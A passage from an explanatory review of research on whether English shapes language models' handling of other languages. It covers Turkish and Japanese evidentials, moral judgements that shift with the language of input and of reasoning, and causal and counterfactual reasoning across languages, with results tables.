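| Gemma-2-9B, tuned on Turkish | 98.8 → 91.9 | 100.0 → 97.8 | 60.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.7 → 89.0 | 88.9 → 92.1 | 81.0 → 77.0 |
| Orbita | 67.5 → 81.5 | 76.0 → 57.9 | 91.0 → 84.0 |
| WiroAI-8B, Turkish-focused | 91.5 → 95.2 | 88.9 → 90.9 | 15.2 → 11.0 |
| Trendyol-7B, Turkish-focused | No usable answers | No usable answers | 0.0 → 0.0 |

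Gemma-3-27B did best. When it could use any verb, its share of -DI fell from 98.5 per cent with trusted sources to 88.9 per cent with untrusted ones. The evidence from this prompt is probably weaker than the statistical test suggests, because the researchers counted all three answers to each sentence separately, and a model's repeated answers are likely to be similar. But the shift was also significant with the past-tense prompt, where they counted each sentence once. With that prompt, Gemma used -mIş for 2 sentences with trusted sources and 15 with untrusted ones.

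Most of the other models showed no reliable effect of trust. With the open prompt, Orbita used -DI significantly more for untrusted sources, the opposite of what people did. In the A-or-B task, most models shifted slightly toward the human pattern, but no individual result remained significant after correction for the number of models tested.

Many answers were also unusable because they had neither ending. Even Gemma-3-27B used one of them in only 64.5 per cent of its answers to the open prompt, and Trendyol-7B never did. Some of the unusable answers may have been good Turkish, since more than a quarter of people's answers also had neither ending. When the prompt asked for the past tense, 96 per cent of Gemma's answers were usable, but still none of Trendyol's were.

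Another weakness of the A-or-B task is that -DI was always option A, so the test cannot show whether a model was choosing the ending -mIş or the letter B. WiroAI-8B may have been choosing the letter, since it rarely chose A but wrote -DI in about nine out of ten of its usable answers to the other prompts.

Gemma uses -DI heavily, as it would if it treated Turkish as having a single past tense, like English. But the models trained or tuned on Turkish were generally no better at responding to trust, which counts against attributing the pattern simply to English. Some of them started out as multilingual models, so Turkish training may not have removed earlier influence from English. A model could also favour -DI without influence from English if -DI is more common in Turkish text.

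The benchmark cannot show whether models distinguish what a speaker saw from what the speaker heard from others, because all the information in it is second-hand. A test based on the photographs of the woman and the present would be more direct.

### Other people's feelings in Japanese

Japanese restricts how speakers describe other people's feelings. A speaker can say *watashi wa samui* ("I feel cold"), but *haha wa samui* sounds wrong for "my mother feels cold", because the speaker cannot feel the mother's cold. Speakers usually use an evidential expression instead, as in *haha wa samusō da* ("my mother appears to feel cold"). Narrators of novels are an exception, because they can know what every character feels.

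English speakers can say "my mother is cold" without any such marking, so a model that followed English would leave the evidential out. Gambardella, Kojima and colleagues (2025), in *Inconsistent Tokenizations Cause Language Models to be Perplexed by Japanese Grammar*, tested six models with 7 to 10 billion parameters. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a sentence more predictable. For a sentence of N tokens, t₁ to t_N, it is

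PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)]

A model that has learned the rule should give "my mother appears to feel cold" a lower perplexity than the direct form. Only Weblab-10B, a model specialised in Japanese, did so on average. Two versions of Swallow, which also had extra training in Japanese, gave the direct form a lower perplexity, as did Llama 2 and Llama 3. Mistral gave both forms about the same perplexity.

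Gambardella and colleagues blame inconsistent tokenisation. Llama 3's tokeniser handles *samui* (cold) and *itai* (painful) well. But when an adjective ending in *-shii*, such as *kanashii* (sad), takes an evidential, the tokeniser has to break a character into bytes, which the model finds very improbable. Leaving out the badly split words reversed Llama 3's preference:

| Words tested | Median perplexity, direct form | Median perplexity, evidential form |
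|---|---|---|
| All feelings | 6,900 | 37,000 |
| Only those the tokeniser handles well | 3,900 | 1,300 |

The researchers suggest that Weblab did well because its tokeniser, designed for English, splits nearly all Japanese badly, so the correct form is at no special disadvantage.

For five of the six models, direct statements about the speaker's own feelings were less predictable than the same statements about the speaker's mother. Neither English nor the Japanese rule explains this, since both are acceptable in English and only statements about the speaker's own feelings are normal in Japanese. Perhaps *watashi* ("I") was rare in such sentences in the training data, because Japanese speakers often omit it.

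The researchers then asked versions of Llama 3 and Weblab trained to follow instructions to translate four English sentences into Japanese, 100 times each.

| English sentence | Llama 3: evidential | Weblab: evidential | Weblab: other correct wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| My mother is cold | 0 | 47 | 53 |
| My mother is embarrassed | 32 | 90 | 10 |
| My mother is lonely | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| My mother is in pain | 0 | 0 | 6 |

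Llama 3 produced the evidential in only 32 of its 400 translations and never used another correct wording. Tokenisation cannot fully explain this, because Llama 3's tokeniser handles the Japanese words for "cold" and "painful" well, yet the model never used an evidential with them. Copying the structure of the English sentence is a plausible cause, but Weblab translated the same sentence about a mother feeling cold correctly every time. Gambardella and colleagues acknowledge that the models also differ in how much Japanese they were trained on.

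### What the three views predict

If English shapes a model's concepts, the model should neglect how the speaker knows something, because English doesn't require speakers to mark it. The frequent use of Turkish -DI and the direct Japanese translations both fit this prediction. But training on more Turkish should then help, and the Turkish benchmark shows no general improvement from it.

Supporters of a neutral shared space would expect a model to represent how somebody knows something and then mark it as each language requires. People can have such a concept without marking it in their grammar. When Ünal and colleagues asked English speakers whether they had seen or inferred the events in the photographs, the English speakers tended to answer "inferred" for the same events that Turkish speakers described with -mIş (a correlation of 0.62). If models have a similar concept, a model that responds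 to trust with one prompt should also respond to it with another, unless the prompt interferes, but most did not. Karakaş and Şimşek did not test the models in English, so the models may lack the concept or may be unable to express it in Turkish.

If English enters through text, tokenisers and phrasing, Llama 3 should have more trouble with badly split words, and it does. This view accounts for the errors with "cold" and "painful" only if translated training text or the English prompt also played a part. Translated text may also explain the Turkish results, because a model trained on translations that turn English past tenses into -DI would learn to overuse it. Neither study examined training text, so this explanation remains untested.

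### Evidentials lost and invented in translation

Korean, Quechua, Tibetan and Bulgarian also have evidentials, but there seems to be little research on whether models use them correctly. Materials for testing this exist. *K-UniMorph* (2023), a dataset of Korean word forms, labels hearsay endings such as *-dae* and an inference marker, *-gess-*. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a translation project for 1,600 languages, includes direct, reported and inferred evidentials among the grammatical features it used to build its text collection. A test would also need contexts that determine which marker a native speaker would choose.

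Mistakes could do the most harm when readers need to know who witnessed an event. If a model translates a Turkish witness's *görmüş* as "saw", a court may take hearsay for eyewitness testimony. In an emergency, rescuers may need to know whether someone saw a bridge collapse or only heard about it. *Tense, aspect and mood based event extraction for situation analysis* (2020), which describes software for crisis management, labels Turkish reporting verbs such as "stated" as hearsay and verbs such as "turned out" as inference. A translation that drops the evidential can remove the information that such software labels.

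Translation into Turkish can also make a claim sound better supported than it was. Ünal and Papafragou describe an experiment in which misleading information influenced Turkish adults more when it had -DI and the original, accurate information had -mIş than when the endings were swapped. A model that translates an English rumour with -DI could therefore make it more convincing to Turkish readers.

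## Moral judgements in different languages

If a model turns Turkish hearsay into eyewitness testimony, anyone who knows Turkish can spot the mistake. Moral judgements are harder to check, because people who share a language often disagree about right and wrong. The same person may even judge a case differently in another language, for reasons that have little to do with the distinctions the language draws.

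### Dilemmas in a foreign language

In the footbridge dilemma, a small train will kill five people unless the participant pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Psychologists call pushing him the utilitarian choice, because it saves the most lives, and refusing the deontological choice, because it respects a rule against killing. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reports a foreign-language effect among 725 students given this dilemma: 44 per cent of those who read it in a foreign language would push the man, compared with 18 per cent of those who read it in their native language.

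Some of the students were native English speakers who had learned Spanish, and the others were native Spanish speakers who had learned English. The table shows how many would push the man.

| Native language | Dilemma in English | Dilemma in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| English | 18% | 40% |
| Spanish | 47% | 19% |

Each group was more willing to push the man when using its foreign language, whichever language that was. If Spanish vocabulary or grammar favoured pushing him, both groups should have been more willing in Spanish. The effect is therefore not a classic case of linguistic relativity, which would depend on the distinctions in a particular language.

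Poor comprehension does not explain the result either. The students also considered a dilemma in which they could divert the train to a track where it would kill one person instead of five. In both languages, about 80 per cent said they would. If students had misunderstood the foreign language and answered at random, the figure in that language would have been closer to 50 per cent.

Costa and colleagues suggest that a foreign language arouses weaker emotions, which makes it easier to consider pushing someone to their death. The effect was larger among students who rated their foreign language below average (32 percentage points) than among the others (20 points). However, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, found weaker emotions in both dilemmas but changed judgements only in the footbridge one. They propose that people have less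 access to social and moral norms in a foreign language. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational* (2026) argues that the extra effort of using a foreign language pushes people towards simply counting outcomes. All three explanations concern how people process a language they know less well, not which moral concepts it has words for.

Later research found a smaller effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 9,672 people. On average, judgements in the two languages differed by 0.23 standard deviations, a small difference. The difference was 0.32 for dilemmas that involve personally harming somebody, like the footbridge, and 0.11 for impersonal ones, like diverting the train.

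Researchers disagree about what makes the effect stronger or weaker. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between pairs of languages from the same family and pairs from different families. *The foreign language effect on decision-making* (Circi, Gatti and colleagues, 2021) found that similarity between the languages mattered but proficiency did not. *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) found that more proficient speakers were less likely to make the utilitarian choice. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments and found the effect in nearly 85 per cent of those that tested personal dilemmas on people with intermediate proficiency, but inconsistent results among highly proficient speakers.

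Language models handle some languages much better than others, so a model's moral judgements could change in a language it handles less well even if English moral categories had no influence.

### Moral foundations

Dilemmas about trains reveal little about what else people consider important. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004, holds that people everywhere share a few basic moral concerns but give them different weight. Psychologists measure these concerns with a questionnaire. Its current version has 36 statements, and people rate how well each one describes them on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging the ratings gives a score for each of six foundations:

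- care: protecting people from harm
- equality: giving everyone the same opportunities and resources
- proportionality: rewarding people according to their contribution
- loyalty: standing by one's group
- authority: respecting hierarchy and social order
- purity: avoiding contamination and protecting what is sacred

The scores measure what people say they value, which may differ from how they judge a particular case. An earlier version of the questionnaire suited Western populations better than others, so its developers tested the new version in 25 populations.

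In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave the new questionnaire to four models, all now old, in eight languages. Each model answered it 100 times in each language. Scores varied with both the language and the model, and language affected some models more than others. Aksoy concluded that the models do not uniformly impose English moral norms.

When Aksoy compared the languages in pairs, English did not differ significantly from the others on most moral foundations. The main exception was Spanish, which differed more on proportionality, loyalty and authority. The similarity to English could mean that the models carry English values into other languages, or that they correctly reflect values people share.

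Aksoy also compared the models with 100 speakers of each of six languages. The models' scores were closest to people's in English and deviated most in Arabic and Japanese. The larger deviations could reflect imposition or degradation. The results cannot show which, because Aksoy compared the models' answers in each language only with those of that language's speakers.

Questionnaire answers might also be learned phrases unconnected to how a model judges cases. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence against this in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. In 14 models, they found separate directions in the latent space for five foundations, and steering a model along one of them changed its moral answers predictably. But they derived the directions from scenarios based on a set developed in English, so the result does not show that a model uses the same directions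 when judging a case in Chinese.

### Comparing models with native speakers

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports less reassuring results than Aksoy. The revised version covers 13 models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in six languages. One of its four collections of dilemmas includes judgements from native speakers of each language, so the researchers could compare, for example, a model's Hindi answers with what Hindi speakers thought. Their score is 1 when all of a model's answers match the majority view.

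| Language | Agreement with native speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation cannot explain these differences, because the collection was available in each language from the start. On another collection, with judgements from Chinese annotators, the models did best in Russian (0.51) and slightly worse in English, Chinese and Spanish. If the models had applied Chinese norms when working in Chinese, they should have done best in Chinese.

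The scores alone do not establish that the models applied English norms instead. If each dilemma had two possible answers, each right half the time, a model that always gave the same answer would score about 0.33, close to the Hindi result. This suggests that many of the models could barely do the task in Hindi.

The models' explanations varied less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another model label the ethical approach in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, one of the best models they tested. The most common approach was utilitarian in every language except Hindi, where it was reasoning about duties and rules. The foreign-language effect in people would suggest the opposite, since Hindi was the models' weakest language. Farid and colleagues regard the shared preference for utilitarian reasoning as Western, but people in many cultures weigh consequences, and the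 study has no explanations from native speakers for comparison.

The researchers also tested whether the moral values of native speakers who judged a dilemma predicted the models' choices. No moral foundation was a significant predictor in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and care was not a significant predictor in any language. So although the models' judgements varied with language, they had little connection with its speakers' values.

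Farid and colleagues also searched the public training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B, for phrases that appeared in its answers. For Chinese answers, about 89 per cent of the matching web documents were in Chinese. This is weak evidence of where the model's moral ideas came from, because a search for exact phrases will mostly find text in the same language as the answer. It would miss a principle that the model learned from English and expressed in Chinese.

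### What the same verdict in two languages means

Aksoy reaches different conclusions from Farid and colleagues partly because a difference between languages can be good or bad, and so can the lack of one. If a model judges the same case in English and Chinese, whether its verdicts should differ depends on what speakers of the two languages think of the case.

| Model's verdicts | English and Chinese speakers agree | English and Chinese speakers disagree |
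|---|---|---|
| The same | The model may simply reflect the shared view | Imposition, if the model sides with English speakers |
| Different | At least one verdict is wrong, probably through degradation or chance | Cultural fit, if each verdict matches that language's speakers |

Researchers therefore need native speakers of each language to judge the same cases in that language. Because of the foreign-language effect, Chinese volunteers who read an English version might give more utilitarian answers than they would in Chinese, and those answers would be a misleading standard.

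Much of the research on models has looked for differences between languages. Aksoy cites a 2024 study by Vida and colleagues that used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and found inconsistent preferences across ten languages. A 2025 study of trolley problems by Jin and colleagues also found systematic shifts between languages. Farid and colleagues describe newer work by Nair and colleagues (2026), which found that models categorised the same situations involving help differently in ten languages. These differences are evidence against the idea that models apply a single English standard in every language, but they do not show that models reflect the views of each language's speakers. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing this by comparing models with international surveys of values, and found that models still matched Western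 populations better than non-Western ones.

### Separating the input language from the reasoning language

When researchers compare a model's moral judgements in English and Chinese, they usually change both the language of the dilemma and the language in which the model reasons. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) changed them separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*. In one of their stories, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it worked in English and supported them when it worked in Chinese.

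The researchers used 847 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They adapted another 1,048 from a Chinese collection of moral questions, and used models to translate each set into the other language. They told a model, for example, that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks only in Chinese. Nine of the 13 models completed all four combinations of input and reasoning language. Two others did not reason in Chinese when instructed to, and the last two did not produce separate reasoning.

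For each combination, let Y be the percentage of stories in which a model judges the author to be in the wrong. The first letter in brackets is the input language and the second is the reasoning language, with E for English and C for Chinese. The two effects are:

Δ_input = ½ ( |Y(C, E) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(E, C)| )

Δ_reasoning = ½ ( |Y(E, C) − Y(E, E)| + |Y(C, C) − Y(C, E)| )

The first formula measures how much the result changes when the input language changes and the reasoning language stays the same, averaged over the two reasoning languages. The second measures the effect of changing the reasoning language while the input language stays the same. The vertical bars remove minus signs, so that a rise and a fall do not cancel out.

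Ernie-4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave these results on the Reddit stories:

| Input language | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing the input language moved the figure by 2.5 points when Ernie reasoned in English and by 2.8 when it reasoned in Chinese. Changing the reasoning language moved it by 21.2 or 26.5 points, depending on the input language.

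Ernie was an extreme case. Li and colleagues report that, across the nine models, the reasoning language had an average effect of 7.2 points on the Reddit stories, compared with 3.5 for the input language. For the Chinese stories, the figures were 6.9 and 3.3. When they repeated the Reddit test with Google Translate, the reasoning language again had about twice the effect of the input language, so the choice of translator probably doesn't explain the difference.

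The factor of two is less certain than it appears. Averaging the percentages listed for the individual models gives effects of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit stories, and 6.2 and 2.0 points on the Chinese ones. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets, but the ratio is about 1.6 for the Reddit stories and 3 for the Chinese ones. Among the six models that nearly always reasoned in the requested language, the reported ratio was 1.46.

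The result also concerns overall percentages, which can hide changes in individual verdicts. If ten verdicts change from "wrong" to "not wrong" and ten change the other way, the overall percentage stays the same. On the Reddit stories, changing the input language and changing the reasoning language each reversed about 18 per cent of verdicts. On the Chinese stories, changing the input language reversed 16 per cent and changing the reasoning language 13 per cent. The reversals from changing the input language cancelled out more, whereas reasoning in Chinese tended to make models more lenient.

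### Why reasoning in Chinese changed the verdicts

The experiment controls the language in which a model writes its reasoning, but not its internal computation. These can differ: on exam questions, Qwen3-32B wrote in one language while its middle layers, decoded with the logit lens, gave words in another. So a change in verdicts does not show that a model switched from English to Chinese moral concepts.

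The instruction to reason in English may itself have caused part of the change, perhaps because it told the model that it was a native English speaker. When Li and colleagues gave Ernie this instruction with the stories in their original Chinese, it never reasoned in English. It still judged 43.6 per cent of the writers to be in the wrong, compared with 31.5 per cent when the researchers told it to reason in Chinese.

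In a small test with 30 stories, researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would use in English. This reduced the number of reversed verdicts by only 12 to 33 per cent, so the models could not, or did not, fully separate the language from the standards.

Another possibility is that models reason less thoroughly in Chinese. Their Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as their English reasoning. Much of this gap is because the same content takes fewer characters in Chinese, but Li and colleagues found that lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter reasoning.

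Chinese annotators found the story's author in the wrong in half of the cases. All 13 models were more lenient than that in English, and 12 of them moved further from the annotators' rate when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. This counts against the explanation that the models were adapting to Chinese norms, which should have brought their verdicts closer to the annotators'. The 50 per cent figure is only a rough standard, however, because the researchers derived it from answers to multiple-choice questions that they had rewritten as stories, and because two groups can have the same overall percentage while disagreeing about every story.

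The models' priorities changed less than their severity. Li and colleagues had five models rate each story, from −2 to +2, on how far its author was guided by each moral foundation. They then estimated how these ratings affected a model's verdicts:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ_d β_d x_d

Here p is the probability that the model judges the story's author to be in the wrong, and x_d is the story's rating on foundation d. A positive β_d means that the model is harsher when that foundation guides the author, and β₀ is the model's general severity. On the Reddit stories, Ernie's β₀ fell from 0.22 when everything was in English to −0.94 when everything was in Chinese. But the ranking of the foundations by β_d stayed similar across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Stable priorities could mean that the models applied English priorities in Chinese, or that English and Chinese speakers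 have similar ones. We can't tell which without the same estimates for people.

### Filial piety and two kinds of authority

Concepts with no close English word provide a more specific test. Chinese *xiào*, usually translated as "filial piety", combines respect for one's parents, obedience to them and care for them in old age. English speakers recognise these duties but have no everyday word for all three. Confucian ethics distinguishes *xiào* from *zhōng*, loyalty to institutions.

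The questionnaire puts deference to parents and to employers under the same foundation, authority. A model that gives great weight to deference to parents and little to deference to employers could get the same score as one that does the opposite. Li and colleagues noticed the problem because most authority conflicts in the Reddit stories were about families, while most of those in the Chinese stories were about workplaces and public institutions.

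They therefore divided authority into family authority and institutional authority. A model classified each story as mainly about one or the other, or about both. If a story about a father and daughter had an authority rating of +2, it received +2 for family authority and 0 for institutional authority. A story involving both kinds received the full rating for each.

Dividing authority in this way reveals differences that a single score would hide. When everything was in English, Claude Sonnet 4 was harsher on Reddit authors guided by family authority (β = 0.19), while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was more lenient (β = −0.15). But the division hardly improved predictions of the verdicts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy rose from 0.764 to 0.768 in English and from 0.778 to 0.782 in Chinese.

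Between the all-English and all-Chinese runs on the Reddit stories, the family coefficient fell in three of the nine models and rose in six, mostly by small amounts. If working in Chinese made models apply the concept of *xiào*, their judgements of authors who deferred to their families might be expected to become more lenient, which would lower the coefficient.

Family authority is also a poor substitute for *xiào*. In one Reddit story, a woman asked her sister and brother-in-law, who were staying in her home, to stop showering together. A model's response in English was that this was an unnecessary restriction. Its response in Chinese was that homeowners may set rules and that shared bathing can be awkward in Chinese families, although nothing in the story suggested that the family was Chinese. The case involves household authority but no duty to parents. A measure of family authority would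 miss a son who looks after his elderly mother without obeying her, since the questionnaire would probably count that as care. To test *xiào*, researchers could write stories in which obedience and care conflict, such as one about a daughter whose sick father orders her to take a job abroad, and compare the models' judgements with those of Chinese and English speakers.

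## Reasoning in English about questions asked in other languages

Many models judged people in moral stories more leniently when researchers told them to reason in Chinese instead of English. Here the language of reasoning changed the models' conclusions, while on questions with the same right answer in every language, such as sums, it can change only how often they are right. The difference matters because many models reason in English by default, even when the user writes in another language. Psychologists had a similar dispute over whether a language changes how its speakers reason or only how well they understand the question.

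### Bloom's story about a philosopher

English verb forms can show that something did not happen. "If it rained, plants grew" leaves open whether it rained, but "if it had rained, plants would have grown" implies that it did not. Chinese has no construction reserved for such counterfactual statements. In *The Linguistic Shaping of Thought* (1981), Alfred Bloom argued that Chinese speakers therefore reason about them "less naturally" than English speakers do.

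*Language and counterfactual reasoning in Chinese, English and ChineseL1-EnglishL2 reasoners* (Bassetti, 2021) describes Bloom's main test. Participants read about Bier, an invented eighteenth-century philosopher who did not know Chinese. They read that if Bier had been able to read Chinese, he would have discovered that Chinese philosophers studied how natural phenomena are related, been influenced by these philosophers, created a new theory and influenced Western philosophy with it. Participants had to say which of these things had happened, and Bloom accepted only "none of them" as correct.

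By this standard, 97 per cent of American students answered correctly, compared with 63 per cent of Chinese students and 46 per cent of Chinese adults who were not students. When some of these adults later took the test in English, 86 per cent answered correctly. Bloom concluded that the difficulty came from the Chinese language, not a lack of ability.

Au (1983), in *Chinese and English counterfactuals*, tested Bloom's claim again in a series of studies and found no evidence for it. Au and other critics also objected to the wording of Bloom's Chinese story. Bloom replied that the participants in the failed replications knew English, so their results could not show how people who know only Chinese reason.

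The objection to the wording is serious because Chinese speakers do have ways to signal a counterfactual. Feng and Yi (2006), in *What if Chinese had Linguistic Markers for Counterfactual Conditionals?*, collected 200 sentences for each of several possible signals and had two native speakers judge them. They judged 91 per cent of the sentences with *yaobushi* ("had it not been the case") to be counterfactual, 83 per cent of those with *zao* ("early"), and only 9 per cent of those with *de hua*, a common ending for an if-clause. *Yaobushi* and *zao* also made readers more likely to interpret an otherwise identical sentence as counterfactual.

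A translation that leaves out these signals can be less clear than the English. In the version Bassetti used, the if-clause literally means "if he can read Chinese", so the story also had to state that Bier could not. If Chinese readers misunderstand an unclear translation, their lower scores look like an effect of grammar on reasoning even if they reason as English speakers do.

Another problem is that Bloom counted the logically correct answer as wrong. Bier did not know Chinese, but a missionary could have explained Chinese philosophy to him, so one cannot tell whether it influenced him. When Bassetti offered this answer as an option, Chinese speakers chose it in 14 per cent of their answers and English speakers in 3 per cent.

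Some differences between the groups remained. Older Chinese participants, who had left school before English became a subject there, were more likely than other groups to think that Bier had influenced Western philosophy. Bassetti attributes this to culture and education, because younger Chinese participants did not show the same tendency. But the younger group had also studied English, so the comparison does not fully answer Bloom's reply to the critics. Gentner and Yeh (2005), in *Reasoning Counterfactually in Chinese*, found that English speakers were more accurate only when the task required specific contextual information. The remaining effect may therefore concern how people recognise a counterfactual rather than how they reason about it.

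### Causes and effects in Chinese and English

In *Under the Shadow of Babel*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether language affects how models reason. Their dataset, BICAUSE, contains 400 chains of events in matching English and Chinese versions. In one chain, a toaster heats, bread toasts and an aroma spreads, and the model has to give the final result of the toaster heating. The reversed version starts with the aroma, which is "due to" the bread toasting, which "originates from" the toaster heating.

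Most of the analysis concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a layer updates a token's vector. For each part of a sentence, c, the researchers calculated the average share of attention its tokens received from later ones:

r_c = (1/|T_c|) Σᵢ [ Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ / Σⱼ Σₖ Aⱼₖ ]

T_c is the set of tokens in part c, i is one of those tokens, j runs over the tokens after i, and Aⱼₖ is the attention that token j gives to token k. Dividing by the total corrects for differences in sentence length.

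In Qwen1.5-1.8B, a small Chinese model, attention rose and fell at similar layers in Chinese and English. But subjects and the words for "once" and "if" received more attention in Chinese, while verbs and the words for "then" and "therefore" received more in English. The model attended most to the cause in Chinese, whereas its attention was more even in English. When the researchers reversed the Chinese chains so that the effect came first, the model attended too much to the effect, as if whatever came first had to be the cause.

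Reversal also lowered this model's accuracy, especially in Chinese. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that models absorb habits of reasoning from each language. Their results for larger models make that interpretation hard to accept. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English, forward | English, reversed | Chinese, forward | Chinese, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
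| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 91.0 | 88.5 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 93.2 | 95.5 | 93.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 96.8 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 92.8 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.0 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 95.5 | 97.0 | 92.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 81.5 |

All four larger Qwen models did better on the reversed Chinese chains than on the forward ones. If Chinese gave models a fixed way of reasoning about causes, larger models from the same family should also struggle with the reversed chains. The results are better evidence that small models struggle with unusual word order. Wang and colleagues say that reversed chains are rare in Chinese and probably scarce in training text.

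The attention patterns do not establish a difference in reasoning either, because the researchers did not test whether changing the attention changed the answers. When the model answered correctly in both languages, its internal vectors for the English and Chinese forward chains were very similar. The small model's mistake also followed a Chinese habit of putting the cause first, so the model was not imposing English categories.

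### More varied answers

A model's conclusions on open-ended questions can change without becoming wrong. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) kept the question and answer in English and changed only the language of the reasoning. They began the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of 15 languages, then inserted an English phrase to make the model answer in English.

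The study sampled 15 answers to each of 100 questions. Another model grouped answers that were effectively the same, and the diversity score was the number of groups divided by the number of answers. The table gives the scores as percentages. In the last column, each of the 15 answers came from reasoning in a different language.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hebrew | Average of 14 other languages | All 15 languages mixed |
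|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6 | 29.0 | 41.3 | 36.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2 | 28.8 | 36.9 | 31.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0 | 37.8 | 43.4 | 40.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 38.3 | 41.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 52.1 |

Qwen3-8B gave about four different answers per question when it reasoned in English and about six when it reasoned in Hebrew. On a second set of 100 questions the increase was smaller, and for Qwen3-32B it almost disappeared (from 27.0 to 27.5).

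Xu and Zhang also averaged each model's internal vectors for each language it reasoned in, then measured how far each average was from the English one. Models gave more varied answers when reasoning in languages farther from English, with correlations between distance and variety of 0.72 to 0.88. The researchers suggest that models use different regions of their thinking space when reasoning in different languages, an idea they relate to linguistic relativity.

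The experiment shows that the language of reasoning can affect an answer even when the user never sees that language, but not that reasoning in Hebrew makes a model draw distinctions as Hebrew speakers do. A model may be less consistent in languages it has learned less well, and those languages may also be farther from English. When Xu and Zhang raised the setting that controls randomness, English reasoning eventually became as varied as mixed-language reasoning at a lower setting. Reasoning in other languages lowered quality by only one or two points out of 100 on average, so the extra answers were mostly not nonsense. But DeepSeek-14B's quality score fell from 95.8 in English to 89.2 in Hebrew.

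The researchers also used questions from an international survey of values, and scored how evenly each model's answers spread over the options, out of 100. Mixing reasoning languages raised Qwen3-8B's score from 40.0 to 59.0. In Qwen3-32B, however, asking for novel answers worked slightly better than mixing languages (53.4 against 50.4). Random choices would also score highly, and the score doesn't compare the models' answers with those of people who speak the languages.

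### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A model that writes its reasoning in Thai may still follow a path close to the one it follows in English. Liu and colleagues tested three models built for step-by-step reasoning on mathematical problems in 11 languages. They forced each model to reason in the language of the problem, cut the written reasoning off at different points and asked for the answer immediately. If a model answered correctly before it had written the answer, it had presumably worked it out internally. They summarised this as a score:

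LRS = ∫₀¹ a(r) [1 − g(r)] dr

Here r is the fraction of the written reasoning that the model keeps, and a(r) is the share of problems it then solves. Of these, g(r) is the share in which the answer already appears in the kept text. A high score means that the model can often produce the correct answer before that answer appears in its written reasoning.

On school problems, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German, 0.46 in Thai and 0.30 in both Swahili and Telugu. On competition problems, no model scored above 0.06 in any language, so hidden reasoning seems to have contributed little there. Memory explains part of the result. When the researchers changed one number in problems the models had solved without writing any reasoning, the models still gave the old answer about a third of the time.

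Liu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to see how early the right number became prominent. The pattern across layers was similar in every language. In well-resourced languages, the model's internal vectors also stayed close to those for the same problem in English, which they describe as an English-centred path.

In Thai, the vectors were closer to the English ones when the answer was correct, while in Swahili they were less similar whether the answer was right or wrong. In German, they were nearly as close to the English ones for wrong answers as for right ones, so following the English path did not guarantee a correct answer. The answers were all numbers, so a model following an English-centred path could still give the same answer as a speaker of German or Thai.

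### The cost of reasoning in the user's language

Users can check a model's reasoning more easily in their own language, but making the model reason in that language often lowers its accuracy. Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) found in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* that models generally did better when they reasoned in English, especially on questions in languages with little training text. The advantage was much larger on expert-level science questions than on school mathematics. In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters that reasoned in English outperformed one with 32 billion that reasoned in another language.

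A model that reasons in English about a question asked in another language can mistranslate the question. Saji and colleagues used another model to identify wrong answers that resulted from such mistranslation and that reasoning in the original language would have avoided. On school mathematics, these made up 77 per cent of the errors in low-resource languages and 30 per cent in high-resource ones. Reasoning in English can therefore cause most of the remaining errors even when it is more accurate overall.

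Work from 2026 suggests that the cost comes largely from training:

- *MET* (2026) reports that on moral questions, forcing models to reason in the user's language lowered scores by 2.17 points on average. After training, a model reasoned in that language about 90 per cent of the time and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model had without being forced.
- Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, trained a model to reason in Japanese. It at best matched strong models that reasoned in English, and it did worse than the comparison models on questions about Japanese culture.
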